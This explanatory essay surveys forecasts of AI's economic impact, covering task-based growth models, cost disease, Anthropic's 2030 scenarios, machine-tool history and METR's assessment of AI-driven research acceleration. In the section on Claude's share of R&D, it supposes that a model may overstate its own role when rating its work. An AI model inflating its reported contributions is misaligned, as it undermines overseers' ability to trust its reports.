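gain in productivity ≈ share of all costs spent on the affected tasks × average saving on those tasks

If an insurer spends 20 per cent of its budget on handling claims and cuts that spending by 30 per cent, its total costs fall by 6 per cent. The same calculation works for a whole economy if the savings are small, a result known as Hulten's theorem.

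Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied it to generative AI. He first circulated the estimate in 2024, and it went as follows:

1. AI could affect about 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. Early trials suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27 per cent. Labour was only about half the cost of these tasks, so the overall saving was 14.4 per cent.
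4. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.07 per cent a year.

Two of the forecast's inputs are now dated. The 27 per cent figure came from trials in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers, but agents now do some jobs alone. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of whether firms could recover the cost of a computer vision system built for one purpose. Renting a general model avoids most of that cost.

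*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic, uses newer figures and estimates that AI was involved in about 1.4 per cent of people's work in mid-2026. In its most cautious scenario, this share reaches 4 per cent by the start of 2030 and AI cuts the cost of that work by about a quarter, which raises productivity by 0.7 per cent. This is almost the same as Acemoglu's result, but it arrives about four years sooner.

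Other economists have put very different numbers into the same formula. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. An earlier Anthropic estimate, reported by TIME, was 1.1 per cent a year if AI spread fully within a decade. Acemoglu's estimate was low because his inputs were small, so the formula doesn't necessarily produce low estimates.

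*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu left out the most important ways AI could affect growth, especially through research. Korinek and colleagues include research and still find a small effect by 2030. In their model, research receives a set share of GDP, so research spending rises as the economy grows, but new ideas take decades to accumulate. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 per cent larger in 2030 than without AI. They call this a likely lower bound because the model has no feedback from research to better AI.

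### What if half the work became free?

The formula becomes unreliable when savings are large, because it treats each task's share of costs as fixed. Once a task is nearly free, making it even cheaper saves almost nothing, and people spend most of their money on whatever remains expensive. The economist William Baumol described this effect, now known as *cost disease*, in 1967. Farming is the standard example. Machines made food so cheap that agriculture shrank to a tiny part of GDP, even though food is still essential.

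Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine cost disease with automation. Output *Y* depends on the amount *X* of each task that gets done:

*Y* = (average of *X*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is one half, ρ is −1, and the equation becomes

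*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*X*)

The same equation gives the average speed of a trip, *Y*, when *X* is the speed on each of its stretches and the stretches are of equal length. A driver who covers half the distance instantly still has to drive the other half at the original speed, so the average speed only doubles.

The ceiling on output follows in four steps:

1. At first people do one unit of every task, so *Y* = 1.
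2. Machines take over a fraction β of the tasks and do *x* units of each. If the workers they displace find nothing else to do, people still do one unit of every remaining task, and *Y* = 1 / (β/*x* + 1 − β).
3. As machines become unlimited, β/*x* shrinks to zero, and *Y* approaches 1/(1 − β).
4. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, the same workforce is spread over fewer tasks and does 1/(1 − β) units of each. The ceiling rises to 1/(1 − β)².

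| Share of tasks automated | Most that output can multiply if workers stay put | If workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu's share) | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Once machines are fairly good, improving them further adds little to output. Suppose machines take over half the tasks and workers do not move to the other half. Machines ten times as productive as people would multiply output by 1.82, and infinitely productive ones would multiply it by only 2. This may be why computers changed growth so little. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desk today holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth nevertheless stayed at about 2 per cent.

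The ceilings depend heavily on the elasticity, which economists have not estimated precisely. If it were one quarter, automating half the tasks could raise output by a factor of at most 1.26, or 2.52 if workers moved to the other half. If it were one or more, there would be no ceiling, because enough output from the automated tasks could make up for a shortage of the others. Korinek and colleagues also use one half, but they acknowledge estimates both above and below one. Jones and Tonetti assume a lower value.

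Firms can also get around a bottleneck by dropping the task, as an insurer does when it pays a fixed sum for every late flight instead of assessing each claim. The more freely firms can redesign their products this way, the less we can learn about future bottlenecks from a list of current tasks.

### The last tenth

In the table, automating the first half of all tasks doubles the ceiling for workers who stay put. Going from 50 to 90 per cent multiplies it by five, and going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. The same equation therefore supports seeing AI as a useful tool with modest effects when a few per cent of work is automated, and as transformative at 99 per cent. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the disagreement between the two groups largely to these bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do.

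The table shows levels of output, but growth depends on how quickly the economy moves from one level to the next. If automating half of all tasks took twenty years, doubling output over that time would add about 3.5 per cent a year, and quadrupling it would add about 7 per cent. Aghion and colleagues also calculate how much automation steady growth would require. With an elasticity of one half, firms would have to automate 1 per cent of the *remaining* tasks each year to get 2 per cent growth from automation alone. To get 5 per cent growth, they would have to automate 2.5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and invest enough to supply the machines.

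In their simulation of this path, people do an ever smaller share of the tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks that only people can do become very valuable. Workers would therefore do fairly well even if 99 per cent of tasks were automated, provided they could do the remaining 1 per cent.

The result reverses when computers can do 100 per cent of valuable work, the case the economist Pascual Restrepo considers in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He calls work *bottleneck* if growth can't continue without it and *supplementary* if it can. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work, and growth then depends on how fast they can add computing power. People may keep some supplementary jobs, perhaps in the arts or hospitality, but they can earn no more than the cost of the computing power that would replace them. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of total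 income. The title means that if everyone stopped working, the economy would barely shrink.

So it matters a great deal whether AI will do everything or only almost everything, and we can't determine that from any current statistic. Jones and Tonetti try to estimate the pace from history. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their later growth in total factor productivity. If AI continues this pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, but if it makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

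These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated, a step they call heroic, and they warn that their numbers may change. Some already have, as an earlier version of the paper, which Coey cited earlier in March 2026, suggested that a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest case, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

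### Radiologists after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years. Aghion and colleagues listed radiology among the skilled work that AI might automate. But the number of radiologists grew. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016.

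Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and decide which scan a patient needs. Suppose reading takes 40 per cent of a radiologist's time and AI does it instantly. The radiologist can then handle about 1.67 times as many patients, because the other 60 per cent of the work still takes as long as before. If faster, cheaper scans lead doctors to order twice as many, hospitals need 20 per cent more radiologists. If doctors order only 30 per cent more, hospitals need 22 per cent fewer. We can't predict which will happen from the model of tasks alone, because it depends on demand.

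Radiology is weaker evidence for the bottleneck view than people often suggest. AI has not taken over all the reading, partly because hospitals and regulators still want a doctor to be responsible for the result. An ageing population would also have needed more scans even without AI. Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The case shows that a job can survive partial automation of its best-known task, but not what would happen if AI learned the other 60 per cent of the work.

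### Three scenarios for 2030

Charles Jones co-wrote both the bottleneck model and the scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. The scenarios share the model's basic structure, so they help show what has to change for growth to reach 15 per cent.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's work done by or with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
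| Fall in the cost of that work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* likens the modest scenario to the internet, ranks the substantial one above the internet or the railway, and calls the extreme one unprecedented. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the substantial one is not their forecast, but it is close to what the public expects. The researchers asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, ran the answers through the model, and got a median gain in GDP of 8.6 per cent. Opinions varied enormously, and about 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to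 save no time on tasks that suit it.

Growth can reach 15.4 per cent with 70 per cent of people's work still untouched by AI because AI's share rises so quickly, from 1.4 to 30 per cent in three and a half years. The 15.4 per cent figure also covers only the last twelve months. Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 10 per cent a year over the whole period since mid-2026.

To produce this growth, AI would have to improve and people would have to use it, as Korinek points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). In the extreme scenario, AI can help with half of people's work and they use it for 60 per cent of that half, or 30 per cent of all their work. If they used it for only 20 per cent of that half, as in the modest scenario, AI would be involved in 10 per cent of their work, and the productivity gain would be about a third as large.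 Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept the extreme scenario's assumptions about what AI can do and still reject its growth rate.

The supply of chips, buildings and power matters nearly as much. With AI's abilities held constant, the extreme scenario's gain in GDP falls from 32 to 21 per cent if firms find it hard to add capital, and the average wage ends up 9 per cent lower than without AI. If firms can add as much capital as they like at the usual return, GDP gains 43 per cent and the average wage 30 per cent.

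The average also hides large differences between workers. In the standard extreme scenario, office and professional workers earn 11.5 per cent less than they would have without AI, while builders, carers and other workers whom AI doesn't affect directly earn 34 per cent more. Rapid advances in robotics would change this, but Korinek and colleagues leave them out, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Peter McCrory, another of the economists, says the scenarios "are not predetermined".

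### Coyle asks what the growth is for

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle objects that studies like this look at only half of the economy, because they estimate how much more people could produce but seldom consider what people would want it for. A monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have predicted that printing would drive the economy from then on. Printing changed Europe profoundly, but today it makes up 0.5 per cent of British GDP, and electricity generation about 2 per cent. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second, but people didn't put all of the savings into buying more light.

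The shrinking shares pose little problem for the scenarios, since cost disease produces the same result. A technology can also cause a lot of growth and still become a tiny part of GDP because its price fell so far. Coyle's point about wants is harder to answer. She expects people to value trust, relationships and handmade things more. If they insist that humans provide a tenth of what they buy, AI can't automate that tenth, however capable it becomes. In the bottleneck model, output could then grow at most tenfold if workers stayed in their current jobs, or a hundredfold if they moved into the work AI can't do. Those limits are so high that human preferences would do more to protect some jobs than to prevent rapid growth in the next few decades.

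Korinek and colleagues admit they leave out a more immediate problem with demand. People who lose their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and may lay off more people. This matters most in the extreme scenario, where nearly 12 per cent of the workforce is unemployed. Total wages there are only 0.5 per cent higher than they would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 per cent higher. The owners of capital would therefore have to buy most of the extra third of output, either for themselves or as investment. Governments could also tax some of their gains and give the money to people who would spend it. If neither happened fast enough, growth would fall short of 15 per cent even though AI could do everything the scenario assumes.

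### The letter of July 2026

Some economists think governments should prepare before anyone knows which scenario is right. On 13 July 2026, economists and AI experts published an open letter, "We Must Act Now". *Economists Are Comparing the AI Boom to the Industrial Revolution* (Wright, 2026) reports that the letter had close to 200 signatures that morning, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI. The letter warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

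The letter has fewer than 100 words and contains no model, but the bottleneck model gives some idea of what such rapid change would require. To double output in ten years, an economy has to grow by about 7 per cent a year. If automation had to provide all of that growth, machines would need to take over at least half of all tasks at almost no cost, assuming that displaced workers didn't move to the remaining tasks. If they all did, automating 29 per cent of tasks would be enough. Retraining and other help for people who change jobs could therefore make rapid growth easier to achieve as well as less painful.

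The case for acting early doesn't depend entirely on fast growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of bottlenecks are gone, but that the same bottlenecks may make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker has to break only one essential part of the economy. An AI system that was superb at software and mediocre at everything else would add little to GDP, but somebody could use it to hack the financial system.

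## Does AI that helps build AI differ from machine tools that made machine tools?

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios leave out the possibility that AI speeds up growth by doing research that produces better AI. Engineers similarly used each generation of machine tools to build a more precise one, but the economy grew only gradually.

### How a lathe made a better lathe

John Wilkinson fixed Watt's leaky cylinders by adapting a method he had patented in 1774 for boring cannon. According to Brand, it cut the gaps between piston and cylinder from as much as half an inch to a twentieth of an inch. Wilkinson had ordered one of Watt's engines to pump the bellows at his foundry, so a better cylinder helped him make iron for more cylinders. Other engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Even with this feedback, the number of steam engines in England grew from about 2,000 in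 1800 to 10,000 in 1850, doubling roughly every 22 years.

Screws improved in a similar way. A lathe turns a metal bar while a cutter moves along it. To cut a screw, the cutter has to advance by the same distance on every turn. A *lead screw* moves the cutter, so a poor lead screw produces another poor screw. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay*, which reprints part of Roe's history, describes how Maudslay, a London toolmaker, got round this problem in the 1790s. He cut hundreds of screws in wood and soft metal with an angled knife, then used the best as lead screws in his first screw-cutting lathe.

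By about 1800 Maudslay had a sturdier lathe with 28 gear wheels and a lead screw of 30 threads to the inch. If the gears turned the lead screw at half the speed of the bar, the cutter moved half as far on each turn and cut 60 threads to the inch. One good screw could therefore produce many others. His best screw was five feet long, with a nut that gripped 600 threads, and instrument makers used it to mark the scales on astronomical equipment.

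Maudslay's flat metal plates help to explain how a tool can make something more exact than itself. His workers didn't need a flat plate to start with. They made the plates in threes, rubbing each against the other two and scraping away the high spots. Two plates can fit together perfectly if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, but no third plate will fit both. All three fit one another, whichever way the workers turn them, only if all three are flat.

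Machines became much more accurate over these fifty years. The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* describes a surviving lathe that could work to several thousandths of an inch.

| Work | Date | Gap or error, in inches |
|---|---|---|
| Watt's cylinders before Wilkinson | before 1775 | up to 0.5 |
| Watt's cylinders after Wilkinson | from 1775 | 0.05 |
| Maudslay's lathe | about 1800 | several thousandths |
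| Hall's rifle parts | 1820s | about 0.0008 |

The error halved about every eight years from Wilkinson to Hall. The comparison is rough, because a huge cylinder is harder to make accurately than a small rifle part, and Blanc's workers, using files, had nearly matched Hall's accuracy.

### Why it took decades

Faster cutting did little to speed up the rest of the work on a new lathe. People still had to design the gear wheels, cast the iron and find a customer. The Portsmouth block machinery, which Maudslay built, took about eight years. Each extra lathe also needed about as much iron and labour as the last. Knowledge spread mostly through people, such as Whitworth and Nasmyth, who worked for Maudslay before becoming famous toolmakers. A wooden lathe from 1800 was still in use in 1879.

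In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work. He reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). People now call this process *recursive self-improvement*.

AI in 2026 does some, but not all, of the design work for its successors, whereas lathes did none for theirs. AI is also much easier to copy than a lathe, though the copies still need chips and electricity to run.

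### How much of the work does Claude do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it.

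The ratings use an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. "Leading" is one step below full autonomy. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work, but AI at least collaborated in more than 90 per cent of it.

A model may overstate its role when it rates how its own maker uses it. But even if Claude overestimated its share threefold, about as much as the AI reviewers of freelance projects did, it would still have led about 9 per cent of the work, far more than in February.

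The 26 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Suppose it is a share of working time, and Claude does that share instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The job then takes 74 per cent of the original time, so research goes only 1.35 times as fast. If people also finish the collaborative 64 per cent in half the time, the job takes 42 per cent of the original time and research goes 2.4 times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how quickly people and AI do the work they share. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

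Other company figures are narrower. In the second quarter of 2026 each Anthropic engineer produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Tom's Hardware describes a test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, a task with one clear measure of success. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and an unreleased model made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

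### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use.

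The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate varies a lot with the method. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

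Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. Unreleased internal models make a lasting acceleration easier to see, but outsiders can't test them.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR was much less sure of this share than of the acceleration itself. It thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, though it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute.

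*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. But METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

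Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic". Anthropic did invite METR in, but METR accepted no payment beyond free use of the company's models. During the project, Anthropic offered a job to one member of the METR team, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

### Was it AI or more experiments?

METR ruled out *training* compute, but researchers also use computing power to test ideas before a big training run. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that computing power for these tests explains much of the speed-up. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, their employer has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for testing.

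Tadepalli borrows a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 per cent. So if Anthropic increased both together, AI's labour would account for less than half of the gain, well below METR's 80 per cent. However, we can't infer how much computing power Anthropic bought from its strong incentive to buy more.

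Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same METR report and reaches a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Training compute didn't speed up, so doubling overall progress required algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each. With the same computing power for experiments, going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
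3. Researchers have already made the easiest improvements during months of faster progress, so keeping up the pace now takes perhaps ten times the labour.

Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which seems to fit that comparison. But in a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

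The two arguments are partly compatible. Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that experiments didn't get extra computing power. If Tadepalli is right that they did, researchers needed much less help from AI to produce the same acceleration. Anthropic could settle this part of the dispute by publishing how much computing power went to experiments.

### Why self-improvement could fade

Ramez Naam expects very rapid AI progress without an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculated that the feedback from better AI to better AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam thinks that each advance is harder to find than the last and that companies have been spending exponentially more just to maintain the pace of progress. Better AI may therefore be needed to keep progress from slowing down.

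Naam also saw no sign of acceleration. METR's report six weeks later weakened that part of the case but didn't refute the rest, because a company can have an unusually fast year even as each further improvement becomes more expensive. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Explosive AI progress would require models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects friction inside AI laboratories to prevent all three. As companies add agents and computing power, more of the effort goes into repetition, so progress will probably be closer to linear than exponential.

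Lambert's example is the training that turns a basic language model into a useful product. An agent can work on one score indefinitely, but good researchers have to make many improvements work together. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially in doing so without damaging something else. A 52-fold gain on one speed test is little evidence that an agent can do this.

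Salvaggio also objects that METR's measurements relied largely on tasks whose answers a computer can check, the same kind that developers train models on heavily. In an experiment he cites, AI agents received research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they didn't make good use of feedback or give up on approaches that had obviously failed.

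Salvaggio compares AI that helps build AI to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If many copies of one model check each other's research, they may agree because they share a mistake. Maudslay could correct his plates by comparing them, because a curve in one plate left a gap against another. Without an independent test from an experiment or a person, copies of a model may be more like three plates with the same curve that nobody checks for gaps.

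### When does each improvement speed up the next?

Both sides could accept a simple model of what would decide the matter. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research *a* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *b* times as much research. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the second takes *T* × *b*/*a*, the third takes *T* × (*b*/*a*)², and so on. With a first doubling of 12 months, the times are:

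| Research speeds up by (*a*) | Next doubling is harder by (*b*) | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 12 | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |

When *a* is larger than *b*, progress accelerates. The times in the top row would never add up to more than 60 months, however many doublings took place, so ability would become infinite within five years. In practice, something such as electricity or improvements left to find would run out first. In the bottom row, AI keeps helping with its own research, but five doublings take more than eight years.

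For machine tools, *a* was probably only slightly above 1, because a better lathe contributed little to the design of the next one. Existing AI has a larger *a*, but nobody has measured either number well. If AI did double Anthropic's pace, *a* has recently exceeded *b* there, but one year's data can't show whether that will continue.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three links and asks what METR's evidence adds to each:

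- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson finds this link much stronger than expected.
- **More labour produces more research.** Progress doubled without running into a shortage of computing power, which counts against the view that such a shortage makes extra labour nearly useless. A shortage could still become a problem later.
- **More research produces better AI.** Some recent progress may have come from problems that were easier than expected, so this link looks slightly stronger.

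Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks an explosion afterwards "could go either way". Tadepalli's objection matters most for the second link. Davidson assumes that growth in labour sped up while growth in computing power did not. If computing power for experiments also grew faster, the past year was a much weaker test of whether labour alone can keep progress going.

Fully automated research would be important even if *b* stayed ahead. Davidson expects it to make AI progress two to three times as fast without further acceleration. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where people still set the direction but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. That would change the economy a great deal, even without an intelligence explosion.

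### Robots that build robots

Better software can't mine copper or build a factory. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, the research group where Davidson works, argued that physical production could develop its own feedback loop in three stages. First, AI would tell people with little training how to do skilled jobs. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots, doubling in number about once a year. Much later, molecular-scale machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

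This is closer to the history of machine tools than self-improving software is. The first stage is a little like Ford's factory, except that AI would plan the work and could adapt the plan to each worker. A firm could therefore benefit before robots worked well.

Doubling every year would multiply the number of robots by about a thousand in ten years, while the number of steam engines in England took fifty years to multiply by five. Since robots are still too expensive for nearly all the work people do, Forethought's argument depends on AI improving robot design and manufacturing far faster than people have.

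Robots would also have to take over nearly the whole supply chain, including mines, power stations and chip factories. Suppose they could make everything in a new robot except one essential bearing, and people could make only 10 per cent more bearings each year. The robot workforce could then grow by only about 10 per cent a year, however quickly robots made the other parts. AI could help engineers design a robot without that bearing, but they would still have to build it and find out how long it lasted.

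## What have use, productivity and employment shown so far?

Both sides in the argument over how fast AI will take effect expect people to try it quickly but disagree about what will happen next. The number of people with a chatbot on their phone therefore does little to settle the argument.

| | If AI spreads about as slowly as electricity | If AI spreads much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work | Small for many years | Doubling every year or so |
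| Heavy users, such as programmers | Faster tasks, modest gains in finished products | Large gains in finished products |
| National productivity growth | Within its usual range for a decade or more | Above its usual range within a few years |
| Jobs | Gradual change, hard to separate from the business cycle | A clear fall in demand for people in the most exposed jobs |

The table simplifies both views. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on how AI companies use their own models, so little change in the labour market in 2026 is only weak evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect very large effects eventually, so one year of strong productivity growth would not refute their view.

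Software is probably the fairest industry in which to compare the two columns. Programmers got capable agents before most other workers, and few of them need a regulator's permission to use one. If AI has not raised output in software, it is unlikely to have raised it much in insurance.

### How many firms use AI?

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from just over 800 million in October 2025. Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Many people use both, so the two figures can't be added, and neither measures how much each person uses the product.

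The best record for businesses is a US Census Bureau survey that asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent said yes, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). By late 2025, about 10 per cent did. In November 2025 the bureau broadened the question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 17 per cent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the new series rising from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026.

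The bureau then changed the wording again to comply with President Trump's order on "super intelligence". The next two surveys gave 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new term seems to have confused few respondents.

Short runs of these figures can be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use among the largest firms seemed to be slipping, from about 14 to 12 per cent. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader question, AI use among firms with at least 250 employees had risen from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October. Among firms with fewer than 50 employees, it was between 21 and 24 per cent.

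Firms' plans have been a better guide than that chart. A note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 per cent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that use was in line with this by the end of June. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of firms expected to be using AI six months later. By the end of October, 25 per cent were using it, so adoption has been slightly higher than planned. In May, 33.9 per cent of finance and insurance firms were using AI, compared with around 14 per cent of retailers.

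Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but its data cover customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this source with two others and concludes that there is no single adoption rate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) includes a survey of individuals.

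| Who was in the data | What counted as using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A representative sample of US businesses | Any use in the past two weeks | 25.0%, October 2026 |
| More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's data | Any payment for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69%, published February 2026 |
| 1,719 people in 97 countries, surveyed by McKinsey | Regular use in at least one part of the organisation | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |
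| Individuals in the United States | Generative AI used for work | About 41%, November 2025 |

More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, whereas the typical American business is tiny. The Census figure describes that typical business well, but the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI is higher. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18 per cent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 per cent of employment. Some people also use AI at work even though their employer has not formally adopted it.

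### Is this faster than computers or electricity?

It is fairer to compare ChatGPT's users with the people who used an older technology than with the number of factories that had electric motors. The factory comparison is often made, and it makes AI's spread look almost instantaneous. Allen's figure of 41 per cent using generative AI for work comes from three years after ChatGPT's release. The economist Alan Krueger found that about 25 per cent of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and 37 per cent in 1989.

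The internet also spread more slowly than generative AI. The Census Bureau found that about 18 per cent of American households were online in 1997 and 42 per cent in 2000, seven years after the first popular web browser came out. About 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. AI had a great advantage because it runs on computers and connections people had already bought, while a household in 1997 often had to buy a computer before it could go online.

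The historical figures for electricity measure how much of the work the technology did. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power in 1899, about eighteen years after the first power stations opened. If their share had grown evenly, it would have been about 1 per cent after four years. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI was involved in about 1.4 per cent of people's work in mid-2026, a little under four years after ChatGPT. On this measure AI's lead over electricity is small, and it could disappear if we counted from an earlier AI product.

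More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues regularly use AI, but they average only 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

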